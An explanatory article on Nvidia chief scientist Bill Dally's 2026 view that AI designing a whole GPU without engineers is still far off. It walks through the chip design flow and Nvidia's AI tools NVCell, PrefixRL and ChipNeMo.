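# Bill Dally's view that end-to-end automated chip design is still far away

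## What does designing a chip involve?

Designing a chip means turning an idea for an electronic circuit into a file that a factory can use to make it. A large processor contains billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing, so engineers depend on specialised software, called electronic design automation (EDA), at nearly every step. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the EDA market. EDA programs already do much of the work on their own, including placing the transistors. People still decide what the chip should do, write or approve the code that describes it, set targets for the software and fix what fails.

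People disagree about how soon AI could take over those jobs as well, and Bill Dally doubts it will be soon. Dally is chief scientist of Nvidia, which makes the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which much of AI runs, and he heads its research organisation. He joined in 2009 after 12 years at Stanford University, where he chaired the computer science department, according to NVIDIA's profile page, *Bill Dally*. In March 2026 he said that an AI able to design a new GPU on request was still a long way off. The steps between a product plan and a finished layout show how much such a request involves.

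### From a plan to tested code

A project starts with planning. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes how a company studies its current products and its competitors, then sets goals for power, performance and area (PPA), the three measures engineers use to judge a circuit. Area matters because a larger piece of silicon costs more. Architects use these goals to choose the chip's main blocks, the area budget for each, the amount of memory close to each, and the width of the connections between them. The result is a specification that other engineers can build from.

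At the architecture stage, designers make only a few decisions about a circuit such as an adder, which sums two binary numbers. They decide how many bits wide it is, how many copies the chip needs, and how quickly it must produce an answer. A clock signal keeps the parts of a chip in step, and an adder that must finish within one cycle of a 5-gigahertz clock has at most 0.2 nanoseconds.

Engineers then write the design as register transfer level (RTL) code, usually in the language Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. RTL specifies which values move between registers (small stores for bits) in each clock cycle and what operations they undergo on the way. Castañeda and Studer (2019) point out to their students in *Discussion 6* that an adder can be as short as a plus sign, because later software can choose the type of adder and its gates. A designer can also ask for a particular structure.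 *ECE 6745 Lab 6*, a Cornell University course exercise, uses a four-bit ripple-carry adder, which adds column by column, as people do on paper, and passes the carry from each column to the next.

Much of a commercial chip's RTL is reused. According to Wong and colleagues, a company designs about 20 to 30 percent of the RTL itself for most large chips. The rest is largely ready-made blocks licensed from other companies, such as memory controllers.

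In the next stage, verification, engineers check before manufacture that the design behaves as its specification says. This is the longest stage, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Engineers usually use simulation, in which a program runs the RTL on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. The Cornell students simulate every possible input to the four-bit adder, which is easy because two four-bit numbers form only 256 pairs. They then repeat the test in a second simulator that also tracks wires whose value is unknown, which can expose parts of a circuit that start up in an undefined state.

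Even an adder, one of the simplest things on a chip, has too many possible inputs to test them all, since two 64-bit numbers form about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> pairs. For larger blocks, engineers define which inputs are legal and let the software draw millions of them at random. They track coverage, meaning which lines of code and which situations the tests have reached. They also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for all inputs or produces a counterexample. Formal verification suits control logic well, but the proof software runs out of capacity on blocks that process wide streams of data, so it does not replace simulation. Once coverage meets its targets and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the RTL.

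### From code to layout

Synthesis turns the frozen RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are small, reusable layout blocks of fixed height that fit together in rows. Each process node (one generation of a manufacturer's chip-making technology) needs its own library, and a recent node's library holds tens of thousands of cells. The manufacturer also supplies a process design kit (PDK), the files that describe the node to the design tools.

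Synthesis also needs limits from the engineer. For the adder, Cornell University has students set a maximum of 250 picoseconds for any signal to rise or fall and 1 nanosecond for any path from an input to an output. The software tries to meet these limits while keeping area and power low, rather than build the fastest adder it can, so a badly chosen limit produces a poor circuit even when every tool works perfectly.

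The course notes also say that "good ASIC designers are always paranoid and never trust their tools." (An ASIC is a chip for one particular application.) The students therefore rerun the whole test on the netlist. Commercial teams also use equivalence checking, a formal method for proving that the netlist and the RTL do the same thing. They repeat that proof after each later step that alters the gates.

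The next step, place and route, determines where each cell sits on the chip and how the wires between cells run. In Cornell University's *ECE 6745 Lab 7*, the same adder gets a square outline, with cells filling about 70 percent of it. The software puts the cells into rows, connects them to power and ground, and draws the signal wires through layers of metal. A circuit with registers also needs a clock tree, a branching network that delivers the clock signal to all the registers at nearly the same time. This step produces a layout, a revised netlist, and an estimate of every wire's resistance and capacitance.

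Those estimates make a realistic timing check possible. The timing software adds up the delays of gates and wires along every path and compares the slowest path with the limit. In a ripple-carry adder, the slowest path is easy to guess, because a carry may have to travel through every column before the answer is final. In an exercise from Washington State University, the slowest path through a small adder ran from the lowest bit of one input to the last carry and took 0.52 nanoseconds. That delay would meet a 1-nanosecond limit but would be far too long for a 5-gigahertz chip, where a cycle lasts 0.2 nanoseconds.

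For the power check, the software combines the wire estimates with a record from simulation of how often each wire switches. Two further checks concern the drawing itself:

- A design-rule check confirms that the shapes obey the factory's rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the gap between two wires. For advanced nodes the rule manual can run to more than 1,000 pages.
- A layout-versus-schematic check works out from the shapes which circuit they form, and compares it with the netlist. Even the four-bit adder can fail here: Cornell University warns students to expect mismatches from missing power connections.

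When everything passes, the team exports the layout as a GDSII file and sends it to the factory. Engineers call this tape-out, because the file was once sent on magnetic tape. The factory uses the file to make masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto silicon. A set of masks for an advanced node costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first chips usually arrive 8 to 12 weeks later. Wong and colleagues note that this first version rarely goes into production.

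### Why the work loops

Real projects go through these stages more than once. Suppose the adder meets its time limit after synthesis, when the software can only estimate the wire lengths, but misses it after routing because the real wires are longer. The easiest fix is to have the place-and-route software swap in stronger gates or move cells closer together. If that fails, an engineer can go back to the RTL and replace the ripple-carry design with one that works out several carries in parallel, which takes more gates. Testing, synthesis and layout must then run again. If the adder is still too slow, the architects can spread the addition over two cycles, but then every unit that uses the sum has to wait for it and needs new code and new tests.

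Logic errors also send work back, and they can be harder to trace than a slow path. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) describes how code based on a small misreading of the specification can compile and pass basic tests. The mistake shows up several stages later as a low-level failure, perhaps a wrong value on one wire, with little to connect it to the misread sentence.

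Changes become harder to make at each stage. After the RTL freeze, even a small fix needs formal approval, fresh verification and another equivalence check. Designers scatter spare cells across the layout so that they can sometimes correct a bug by rewiring a few of them. After manufacture, a minor fix may need only some new masks, while a major one means repeating the flow from the RTL onward and usually needs a full new set. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) call a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of the process as people now practise it. Such a change undoes finished work and can introduce new bugs just before tape-out.

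### Cost and duration

Krishna and colleagues at Verkor, a startup that builds an AI agent for chip design, estimate that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, hundreds of people and well over $400 million. They present these figures as common knowledge in the industry, and Verkor has an obvious interest in making conventional chip design look slow and expensive.

The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) separately estimated a cost of the same order of magnitude, $725 million for a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre node, as Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. That includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Without software, the total is about $411 million, close to Verkor's figure, though the two may not count the same things. Shilov adds an important caveat that IBS assumes a company that starts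 with no circuit designs of its own and develops everything from scratch. Startups license what they can, and established firms reuse blocks that already work. A company like Nvidia can still spend hundreds of millions or even billions on a new product line, but it spreads the cost over several chips.

Design costs rise as manufacturing processes get smaller, and this trend is clearer than any single total. Earlier IBS figures for the maximum cost, which ETNews reported in *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*, rose from $217 million at 7 nanometres to $416 million at 5 and $590 million at 3. Actual spending may differ.

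Estimates of duration vary more. Faraj Aalaei, chief executive of the chip-design startup Cognichip, told theCUBE, a technology interview programme, that complex chips take five or more years to reach production. He too sells AI meant to shorten that time. The estimates may differ partly because some include planning before the project or repairs after the first silicon, each of which can add many months.

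### What "end to end" can mean

People who say AI has designed a chip "end to end" may mean very different things. Some mean that it took a single small block from text to layout. Krishna and colleagues use the phrase for VerCore, a small processor that their agent designed. Its layout fits in a square 70 micrometres on a side. About 175,000 such squares would fit in the largest area that a lithography machine, which prints a chip's patterns, can expose at once.

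A complete commercial chip is a much bigger project. AMD's MI455X, an AI processor, has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of silicon, along with stacked memory and high-speed links to other chips. The project also includes packaging, the tests that sort good chips from bad ones, and the software needed to use the product. If a company used AI tools at every stage of such a project, it might fairly say it had used AI from end to end, even if engineers chose among the results and fixed the failures.

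Removing those engineers is harder still. End-to-end automated chip design, in the strict sense, means that an AI system turns a statement of what is wanted into a design ready for manufacture, and no engineer decides or repairs anything along the way. In *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) rank automation from L0, where people draw the layout by hand, to L4, where people state what they want and AI runs the whole flow from RTL to GDSII on its own. They found that no agent built on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human involvement.

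Dally's remark is about designing a whole GPU with no engineer involved. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that he would like to ask for a new GPU, go skiing for a couple of days and find it done when he returns. Neither an AI that designs a small processor alone nor a team that brings a commercial chip to market with every engineer using AI tools has done that.

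## What did Dally say, and what reasons did he give?

Dally made the remark in mid-March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, in San Jose. He was on stage with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and the two questioned each other about AI, on topics from energy use to university teaching. Chip design came up about 24 minutes into the video, and Dally mostly praised what AI already does in chip design at Nvidia.

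### The wish and the admission

Dally's most striking example was redrawing Nvidia's standard cell library for a new process node. The library has 2,500 to 3,000 cells, and the job used to take eight people about ten months. In extracts that appear in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on AI*, Dally said that a program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, and that its cells match or beat those designed by people. He also praised PrefixRL, which designs adders and similar circuits, and ChipNeMo, a language model that answers junior engineers' questions about Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia first publicised all three tools between 2021 and 2023, which means that much of Dally's evidence came from tools older than the AI agents of 2026.

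Dally said he would like to say "Design me a new GPU" and go skiing, but admitted that this was far off. No published account quotes that admission in full. Computer Weekly paraphrases him as admitting that "it's a long way off". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* puts only "a long way" in quotation marks. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* uses the phrase "a distant goal". No account reports a date, a number of years, or a milestone that would show the goal was getting close.

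Dally's forecast is hard to test because "a long way" could mean five years or twenty-five. His wish is more specific. The AI would have to finish in a couple of days without help from the person who asked for the design. An AI that took six months, or that had to ask an engineer questions twice a week, would not meet that standard but could still transform the industry.

### Agents that hold meetings

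Computerworld's *What's coming next for LLMs and AI agents?* (2026) reports Dally's sketch of how such a system might work. A "master" agent would call on sub-agents that specialise in particular functions of the chip or in fixing bugs. The sub-agents would negotiate over improvements and try again when the results were poor. "They'll have the same kind of meetings we have, but between agents," Dally said. According to Computer Weekly, he expects the agents to settle the chip's architecture this way.

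Two months later, in a lecture in Singapore, Dally explained the problem that underlies the programs' need for meetings, although he was not talking about agents. The designers of a GPU must decide how to divide the chip's resources among arithmetic, on-chip memory, and the connection to memory outside the chip. If a program needs these in a different ratio, part of the chip sits idle. When a language model is writing its answer, for example, the memory is constantly busy while the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

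Suppose one agent designs the arithmetic units and another designs the on-chip memory. Each could improve its own block by taking area from the other, and testing either block alone would not show which one should get the area. The right split depends on what customers will run on the chip some years later. A master agent would have to make that judgment or get it from a person.

The accounts present all this as a prediction, and none reports that Nvidia has built such a system. Dally assumes that AI would divide the work much as Nvidia's engineers do now.

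### The "long pole"

Verification is the only obstacle Dally names in the published quotations. PC Gamer's transcription of the passage is a little muddled, but he seems to be describing the stretch from an executable model of the GPU (a program that behaves as the chip should) to tape-out. He said Nvidia would like to "collapse that space", and that the "real long pole" in it, meaning the task that determines how long everything takes, is design verification. Nvidia is therefore looking at "how we can use AI to prove the designs work more quickly".

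Dally's point about slow verification is very short, and he may not have meant it as an argument that automatic chip design is far away. In the published extracts, he is explaining how Nvidia spends its time, and he does not say that slow verification is why the automatic GPU is distant. Readers have to make that connection themselves, though it is reasonable, since an AI cannot deliver a finished GPU until something has checked it.

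A slow task is also not necessarily hard for AI. Redrawing the cell library used to take ten months, and a program now does it in a night. The fact that verification takes the longest therefore doesn't by itself show that full automation is a long way off. Dally would also need a reason to think that verification will be harder to speed up than cell layout was, and he gives none in these extracts. His point about verification also doesn't cover the planning that comes before the executable model, when architects decide what sort of GPU to build.

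Dally's admission still deserves some weight because he runs a research group of about 300 people and can see how Nvidia's tools perform on real products, which outsiders cannot. Nvidia also makes its money from AI, so its chief scientist has little commercial reason to play down what AI can do.

### What reporters and readers added

Some of the reasons in the coverage are not Dally's. Tom's Hardware says that AI cannot yet take responsibility for all of verification, so Nvidia must still emulate its designs (run them on special hardware before manufacture) and carry out experiments. That may well be true, but it is the reporter's explanation, not a quotation. The headline's phrase "without human input" is also the outlet's own, though it is a fair reading of the skiing image.

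*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* adds that explaining a company's technology to a junior engineer is very different from designing its next GPU, and calls Dally's restraint "refreshing". PC Gamer's writer joked about ChipNeMo giving junior designers a nonsensical account of a texture unit, the part of a GPU that applies images to surfaces. A junior engineer may notice such an error or ask a colleague about it, but a fully automatic process has no colleague to ask.

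One Tom's Hardware reader also objected that nobody had counted the hours spent building the automation. The overnight run time does exclude the years of work on NVCell, but Nvidia can spread that work over every later process node, so the complaint weakens the claimed saving more than it supports Dally's forecast. Another reader wondered how much repair the designs need after manufacture, which isn't covered in any of the accounts.

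### How the headlines shifted

Outlets differed in what they emphasized. In March, Computerworld described automation of the design process as "the next step" for Nvidia and Google and did not mention how far off Dally thought it was. In April, PC Gamer ran a headline about how heavily Nvidia relies on AI. Its article described AI spreading through Nvidia's design work but left out Dally's doubts, including his "long way" remark.

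Tom's Hardware included both points in its headline, with the time saving first. The headline called the job a "GPU design task", which is accurate but makes a library of small layout blocks sound like a larger share of a GPU than it is. The subtitle of *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists verifying designs among the tasks Nvidia's models do. Dally is more tentative in the quotations and says only that Nvidia is looking at how AI could speed up verification.

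### Dean's answer

Dally asked Dean how close the industry was to an AI model that could run experiments, select its own data and train its successor. Dean's reply, "not quite there yet", is his best-known line from the session. It was about AI research, so it isn't a second expert's opinion on automatic chip design.

Dean's account of AI research resembles Dally's account of chip design. He pointed to neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a neural network. He said researchers mostly had to define such a search in code in 2017, but by 2026 they could describe it in ordinary language, for instance by asking for new ways to do distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The system would then run the experiments, though a person still chose what to look into. Dean called this "a partnership between super-capable researchers and super-capable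 agents".

Dean mentioned Google's success in using AI for chip placement and routing, and cited AlphaChip, the company's system for arranging a chip's blocks. In the published accounts, he does not say whether or when AI would design a whole chip.

Dean raised a practical problem that also applies to chip design. Programmers rarely care how long a compiler takes to start, but an agent works so much faster than a person that such delays begin to take up most of its time. "We're going to need to start to reengineer the tools," Dean said, giving compilers, spreadsheets and documents as examples. The problem is worse with EDA software, because an agent that needs the result of a long simulation must wait for it, however quickly it decides what to do next.

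### Dally's earlier statements

Dally had been describing AI's successes in chip design for years. At GTC in 2022 he spoke about using it to warn designers where wires would crowd in a layout and to move standard cells to a new node. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'* quotes him comparing fixing layout errors in a cell to "an Atari video game". He used the same comparison in 2026 for designing adders. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Is Making Next-Gen GPUs 'Better Than Human' Thanks To AI* (2022) reports his example of a routine design task that AI had cut from three hours to three seconds.

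In August 2023 Dally gave a talk to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. His slides, *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* (Dally, 2023), begin with a diagram showing how GPUs, deep learning and EDA accelerate, enhance or enable one another. In these earlier examples, AI helps with particular jobs. By 2026 his examples also included language models and agents that explore possible architectures, and he was discussing handing the whole design over to AI.

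### The Singapore lecture

Dally returned to the difficulty of building chips in a lecture at the National University of Singapore. He gave it on 20 May 2026, about two months after the conversation with Dean, according to the event page, National University of Singapore's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The recording is dated 8 June. Automation was a side issue in the lecture. NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* describes the lecture as being about whether computing infrastructure can keep up with AI.

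The transcript, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026), has a fuller explanation of why chips are hard to design than the published extracts from GTC. Dally said the calculation a chip exists to perform is usually not the hard part. He and a doctoral student had built a bioinformatics chip around the Smith-Waterman algorithm, a standard method of comparing genetic sequences. "You could write the Verilog for that in an afternoon," he said. The work was in everything around it, including the memory system, the network that carries data across the chip, and the general-purpose programmable parts.

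He then described a way around the problem. A future GPU would come with its memory system, networks and programmable processors already designed, and with space for custom circuits. A user would write a program, and a compiler would decide which parts should run on the programmable processors and which should become dedicated hardware. "We have a long way to go to get there," Dally said.

This goal is much more modest than the one he described at GTC. People would already have designed the parts that Dally considers hardest, and software would add only the specialised core. If that is a long way off, a complete GPU on request should be further away. But Dally did not draw this comparison, and he was talking about compilers and custom hardware, not about what AI agents can do.

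He also gave the students career advice. According to the transcript site's summary, he said that AI agents will take coding jobs but not hardware design. The site's list of main points has a milder version, in which hardware design will offer more opportunities as agents take over *entry-level* coding. Both versions are the site's wording, so they are weak evidence of exactly what Dally claimed. A forecast about jobs also differs from one about technology, because demand for hardware engineers could grow while AI did more of their work, if companies wanted enough new chips.

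According to the summary, Dally also said that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. He cited this figure 22 seconds after someone in the audience asked which areas of computing deserved more attention, so he may have been suggesting that the effort of chip design was one of them. NVCell, his favourite example, saves 80 person-months, which is less than seven person-years, or about 0.2 percent of 3,000. The comparison is rough because one cell library can serve several chips, which would make the saving per chip even smaller.

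### Nvidia's line in July

Another Nvidia executive, Tim Costa, described a broader ambition that summer. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that Costa, who heads the company's computational engineering business, told journalists that "the opportunity is to accelerate the full engineering loop, not isolated tools". Costa argued that chip design had become too complex for traditional methods. A choice about a chip's architecture affects how the chip is made and packaged, how hot it runs and how the whole computer behaves.

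That interdependence is another reason to doubt that automating separate steps will lead to end-to-end automated design, though Costa used it to argue for more AI. He said Nvidia was using its own Vera processor to run the software that designs its future chips, including Rosa, a processor due in 2028. In early tests, one verification program from Synopsys and one from Cadence ran 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on a competing AMD system. Although he was promoting Nvidia's products, Costa still described people as being in charge, saying AI "helps engineers explore far more design alternatives and make better decisions".

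## Which design steps has Nvidia sped up with AI?

NVCell and PrefixRL, two of the tools Dally praised at GTC, design parts of a chip, while ChipNeMo and its companion model BugNeMo generate text that helps engineers do their jobs. Nvidia researchers have described most of this work in papers, in far more detail than Dally gave on stage.

### How NVCell draws a cell

A designer draws a standard cell from a list of transistors and the connections between them. The cell's height is fixed, so the designer tries to make it as narrow as the factory's design rules allow. Ren, Fojtik and Khailany (2021) explain in *NVCell* that this has become harder at advanced nodes because more of the rules involve several shapes at once. A wire that would be allowed on its own may break a rule because of what is next to it.

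NVCell first places the transistors in two rows, one for each of the two types that digital circuits use. It uses simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes, here flipping, swapping or moving transistors, and mostly keeps those that improve a score. The score combines the cell's width, an estimate of how hard the wiring will be, and any broken placement constraints. Early in the search, the method also accepts some changes that worsen the score, which stops it from settling on the first decent arrangement.

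A genetic algorithm then proposes routes for the wires. It starts with a set of candidate wirings that a path-finding program creates by connecting the terminals in random order. The algorithm combines parts of two candidates and makes a few random changes, and the path-finding program then fills in the missing connections. Candidates with the fewest missing connections and rule violations go on to the next round.

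A reinforcement learning agent tries to repair each candidate before it is scored. The agent works only on the lowest metal layer, where the rules are hardest to satisfy. Before each move, it receives the wires on that layer, the positions of the violations and a mask over the routing grid. It then chooses one more grid square to fill with metal. Extra metal can fix a violation when, for instance, a piece of wire is shorter than the rules permit. The agent receives a small penalty for every step and a large bonus when the number of violations falls, so training favours short repairs.

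NVCell's agent needs only the design rule violations reported by a separate checking program. Ren and colleagues consider this the main advantage of reinforcement learning here. Some earlier layout programs needed every design rule written as an equation or inequality, which made them difficult to move to a new node.

The researchers trained the repair agent on a single cell, a flip-flop, which stores one bit, and it then worked on every other cell they tried. Violations arise between wires that lie close together, and many random wirings of one flip-flop contain most of the local patterns found in other cells.

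NVCell, which Dally calls a program based on reinforcement learning, also relies heavily on older search methods. The team built a second reinforcement learning agent that places transistors from left to right. It took seconds on complicated cells, while simulated annealing could take more than an hour. It matched the annealing program's cell width on 84 percent of the test cells.

### From 92 percent of a library to an overnight run

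The 2021 tests covered more than 1,000 cells. For over 92 percent of them, NVCell produced layouts that passed both the design-rule check and the layout-versus-schematic check. About 15 percent of the layouts were narrower than the versions in an existing industrial library, and fewer than 2 percent were wider.

Neowin's *Nvidia just two AI GPUs can do better chip design* quotes Dally as saying in 2022 that moving a cell library to a new technology used to take about ten people most of a year. He said a couple of GPUs could now do 92 percent of the cells in a few days, leaving people to work on the other 8 percent.

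Many of the remaining cells were difficult. For the next version, Ho, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *NVCell 2*, selected 94 that had caused trouble, each with between 14 and 114 transistors. The original program had connected all the wires in only 14 of these cells, and none of its layouts was clean. It failed mainly because it placed transistors in positions that left no room for legal wiring, and this became apparent only when it tried to draw the wires.

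The team made three changes. The first was a better estimate of crowding, which adds the number of contacts a small area needs to the number of wires that must pass through it. An area with six contacts and two passing wires scores eight, and the placement program tries to avoid high scores. With this change, 26 of the 94 layouts came out clean. The second was a neural network that predicts where in the cell the wiring will fail. It takes about half a second, over 1,000 times faster than drawing the wires. The network raised the number of clean layouts to 60, but running it after every move made placement more than four times as slow.

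The third change concerned the pins, the points where a cell connects to the rest of the chip. The original program fixed their positions before it drew any wires. In NVCell 2, the routing program sets them as it draws the wires, which brought the total to 82. Most of the progress on the hard cells therefore came from engineers who worked out why the program was failing and redesigned it, rather than from the repair agent, which already existed in 2021.

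Across the whole test library of more than 1,000 cells, 98.9 percent of the layouts were now clean. Compared with the industrial library, NVCell 2 made 13.9 percent of the cells smaller and 4.3 percent larger. The 13.9 percent is the share of cells that shrank, not the amount of area saved, and some may have shrunk only slightly.

In March 2026 Dally gave a figure of 2,500 to 3,000 cells overnight on one GPU. If the 2023 failure rate of 1.1 percent still held, a library of 3,000 cells would leave 33 for people to finish, compared with 240 at the 2022 rate of 8 percent. Eight people working for ten months drew about 37 cells per person per month, so one engineer could finish 33 average cells in a little under a month. The leftover cells would be harder than average, though, and might take much longer. Dally did not mention any leftover cells in 2026. He said Nvidia was "up to NVCell 2 or 3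 now", and a newer version may have eliminated them.

The speed is believable. If "overnight" means 12 hours, NVCell must finish a cell every 14 seconds on average. In 2021, most cells already took between seconds and a few minutes. The program ran on ordinary processors then, and its developers expected that rewriting it in a faster programming language would make it much faster.

It is less certain how long human designers take. Dally first said about ten people for most of a year and later eight people for ten months, which is nearly the same. But in their 2023 conference slides, Ho and colleagues put the time for a library at "a few months" and described cell layout as still mostly manual. One night is still far shorter than a few months. Dally also said that the generated cells match or beat human designs in power and delay as well as size. The papers from 2021 and 2023 compare them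 with the industrial library only by size, and cover only cells that fit in a single row, although some libraries also contain taller ones.

More recent work uses language models to help with the cells that are still hard. In *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024), a language model adjusts which transistors the layout program keeps together. For 2-nanometre cells that store data, this reduced area by up to 19.4 percent and produced 23.5 percent more clean layouts compared with a leading earlier method. *TOPCELL* (2026) applies a language model to a cell's topology, the way its transistors connect. The researchers trained the model on 2-nanometre cells, and it also worked on more complex 7-nanometre cells without further training.

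### Why an adder is worth redesigning

PrefixRL works on circuits such as adders, where the carries are the hard part. In eight-bit binary, 127 plus 1 is 01111111 plus 00000001. The two 1s in the rightmost column produce a 0 and a carry. Each of the next six columns contains a single 1, which the incoming carry turns into a 0 and another carry. The answer, 10000000, is complete only when the carry reaches the leftmost column. This is the slowest path through a ripple-carry adder, so the adder has to allow time for it in every addition.

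Faster adders avoid the wait by looking at the columns in advance. A column with two 1s generates a carry whatever arrives from the right. A column with one 1 passes an incoming carry along, and a column with two 0s stops it. A group of neighbouring columns behaves in the same way, and a small circuit can work out the group's behaviour from its two halves:

- The group generates a carry if its left half does, or if its right half does and the left half passes it along.
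- The group passes a carry along if both halves do.

To compute whether a carry leaves the last column, an eight-bit adder can merge the first two columns, then merge the result with the third, and so on to the eighth. This takes seven steps in sequence. It can instead merge the columns into four pairs, the pairs into two groups of four, and those into one group of eight. The merges within each level happen at the same time, so this tree needs only three levels.

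The tree needs more circuitry because an adder needs the carry into every column, not just the carry out of the last one. The chain produces all of these carries with its seven merges, while a standard three-level tree uses 12. One of the tree's intermediate results also has to feed four other merges at once. Driving so many gates is slow unless the circuit uses larger gates or adds amplifying ones, and both take up area.

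There are many compromises between the chain and the fastest tree. An eight-bit adder has 21 merges that a designer can include or leave out, which gives about two million combinations before ruling out invalid ones. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 such merges, and the number of combinations has 588 digits, far too many for any program to try them all.

Dally said the aim was an adder that "barely meets timing" and is otherwise as small and low-power as possible. A chip's clock sets the same deadline for every circuit. If an adder finishes early, its answer usually waits in a register until the next cycle, and the extra gates that made it fast waste silicon and electricity. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a 64-bit adder with a delay of 0.186 nanoseconds and an area of 31.4 square micrometres. Making it faster would have little benefit on a 5-gigahertz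 chip, which has a 0.2-nanosecond cycle.

### How PrefixRL searches

PrefixRL represents an adder as a grid in which each square stands for one possible merge. The grid is the agent's state, and each of the agent's actions adds or removes a merge. A fixed procedure then corrects the design so that it still adds properly, and another turns it into logic gates. Synthesis software of the kind engineers use on real chips improves those gates and measures the circuit's area and delay. The reward is the improvement in area and delay.

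The agent learns by Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much each possible move will improve the design in the long run. The best adder depends on the speed a chip needs, so Nvidia trained several agents with different weights on area and delay. Engineers can then choose a small adder that meets the speed they need.

Nvidia scored designs by measuring the finished circuit after synthesis. Counting merges and levels would have taken much less computation, but synthesis changes the circuit a great deal when it resizes gates, copies them or inserts amplifiers, so a design with fewer merges does not always end up smaller. Synthesising a 64-bit adder took about 35 seconds, and Nvidia used 256 ordinary processors for each GPU to keep up. Training for the 64-bit case took over 32,000 GPU hours, or more than three and a half years on a single GPU.

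At equal delay, the program's best 64-bit adder was 25 percent smaller than one from a leading EDA tool. The research paper, *PrefixRL* (2022), reports 64-bit adders up to 30.2 percent smaller than existing designs. These results fit Dally's remark that the program's "totally bizarre" adders are 20 or 30 percent better than human designs, if by "better" he meant smaller. However, the 25 percent reduction is relative to other software's design, not a human's, and applies only to the adder.

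Neither number measures power directly. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists power as part of the agent's reward, but NVIDIA describes a reward based only on area and delay. Its researchers had found that power closely followed area in these circuits, so a smaller adder usually uses less power.

Nvidia has also used PrefixRL in its products. Its Hopper GPU architecture, released in 2022, contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An instance is one copy, and a GPU repeats the same arithmetic circuits many times, so the number of different designs is probably much smaller. This repetition can make the search worthwhile despite the heavy computation it requires, because Nvidia trains the agent once and benefits from every copy.

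### What ChipNeMo learned, and from what

ChipNeMo began as Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) trained these models further on Nvidia's private material, including RTL, test code and hardware specifications. Dally is one of the paper's many co-authors. *ChipAlign* (2024) puts the amount of training material at 24 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The further training took 20,500 GPU hours for the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. That is little more than 1 percent of the GPU hours Meta used for the original training.

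The team then trained the model to answer questions, using general conversations and about 1,400 examples from chip design. Language models sometimes invent answers, so the team also added a search system that finds relevant passages in Nvidia's documents and includes them with the question, giving the model facts to work from.

Liu and colleagues tested three uses:

- **Answering questions.** Engineers wrote 88 questions about Nvidia's hardware and internal procedures. Human judges gave the largest ChipNeMo an average of about 6 out of 7, ahead of GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model.
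- **Writing scripts for EDA tools.** ChipNeMo solved more than 70 percent of the simple tasks, which needed at most four lines of code. A task counted as solved if any of five attempts was right. GPT-4 scored close to zero on a tool that Nvidia had written for itself, because it had never had access to the instructions.
- **Handling bug reports.** On 30 long reports, ChipNeMo's summaries and its suggestions about who should fix the bug scored above 5 out of 7. GPT-4 did better on all of these tasks.

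These results are from 2023, and both Llama 2 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, but the pattern is still informative. Training on Nvidia's private data helped most when the answer depended on facts that only Nvidia had, and least when the model had to summarize a text it was given. A modern general model with access to the same documents might need much less special training, since even in 2023 the search system raised GPT-4's scores three times as much as it raised ChipNeMo's.

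The search system worked well when a question closely matched a passage in the documents, but it often failed to find the relevant material when the answer required wider context. Liu and colleagues note that real engineers are more likely to ask the second kind of question.

By 2026 Dally described ChipNeMo and BugNeMo as part of normal work at Nvidia. According to his remarks in PC Gamer, their training material includes the RTL and architecture specifications of every GPU the company has designed. Dally said one of the biggest gains was that ChipNeMo saves senior designers time they used to spend answering junior designers' questions, though he did not say how many hours. Computer Weekly reports that the system also summarises bug reports and automatically sends them to the right designers. BugNeMo's name suggests that it handles this job, but Dally discussed the two models' training together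 and did not say which model does which tasks.

### Predictors, architecture agents and newer projects

Some of Nvidia's other AI tools save time by predicting the result of a slow calculation. *Nvidia GPU powered AI improves GPU designs*, a Tom's Hardware article on Dally's 2022 talk, gives two examples, voltage drop and parasitics. Voltage drop is the voltage lost as current travels through the chip's power wires, and parasitics are unwanted electrical effects of a layout, such as capacitance between neighbouring wires. A designer with a quick estimate can try several layouts before running the full calculation on the best one.

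Nvidia also uses agents at the architecture stage, long before any layout exists. Tom's Hardware reports that they run many experiments, evaluate different design directions and narrow down the workable configurations, so engineers can choose between them sooner. Of the uses Dally mentioned, this comes closest to deciding what a GPU should be, but it also has the least public evidence. The article paraphrases Dally and gives no name for the system, no measure of the time saved and no example of a decision the agents changed.

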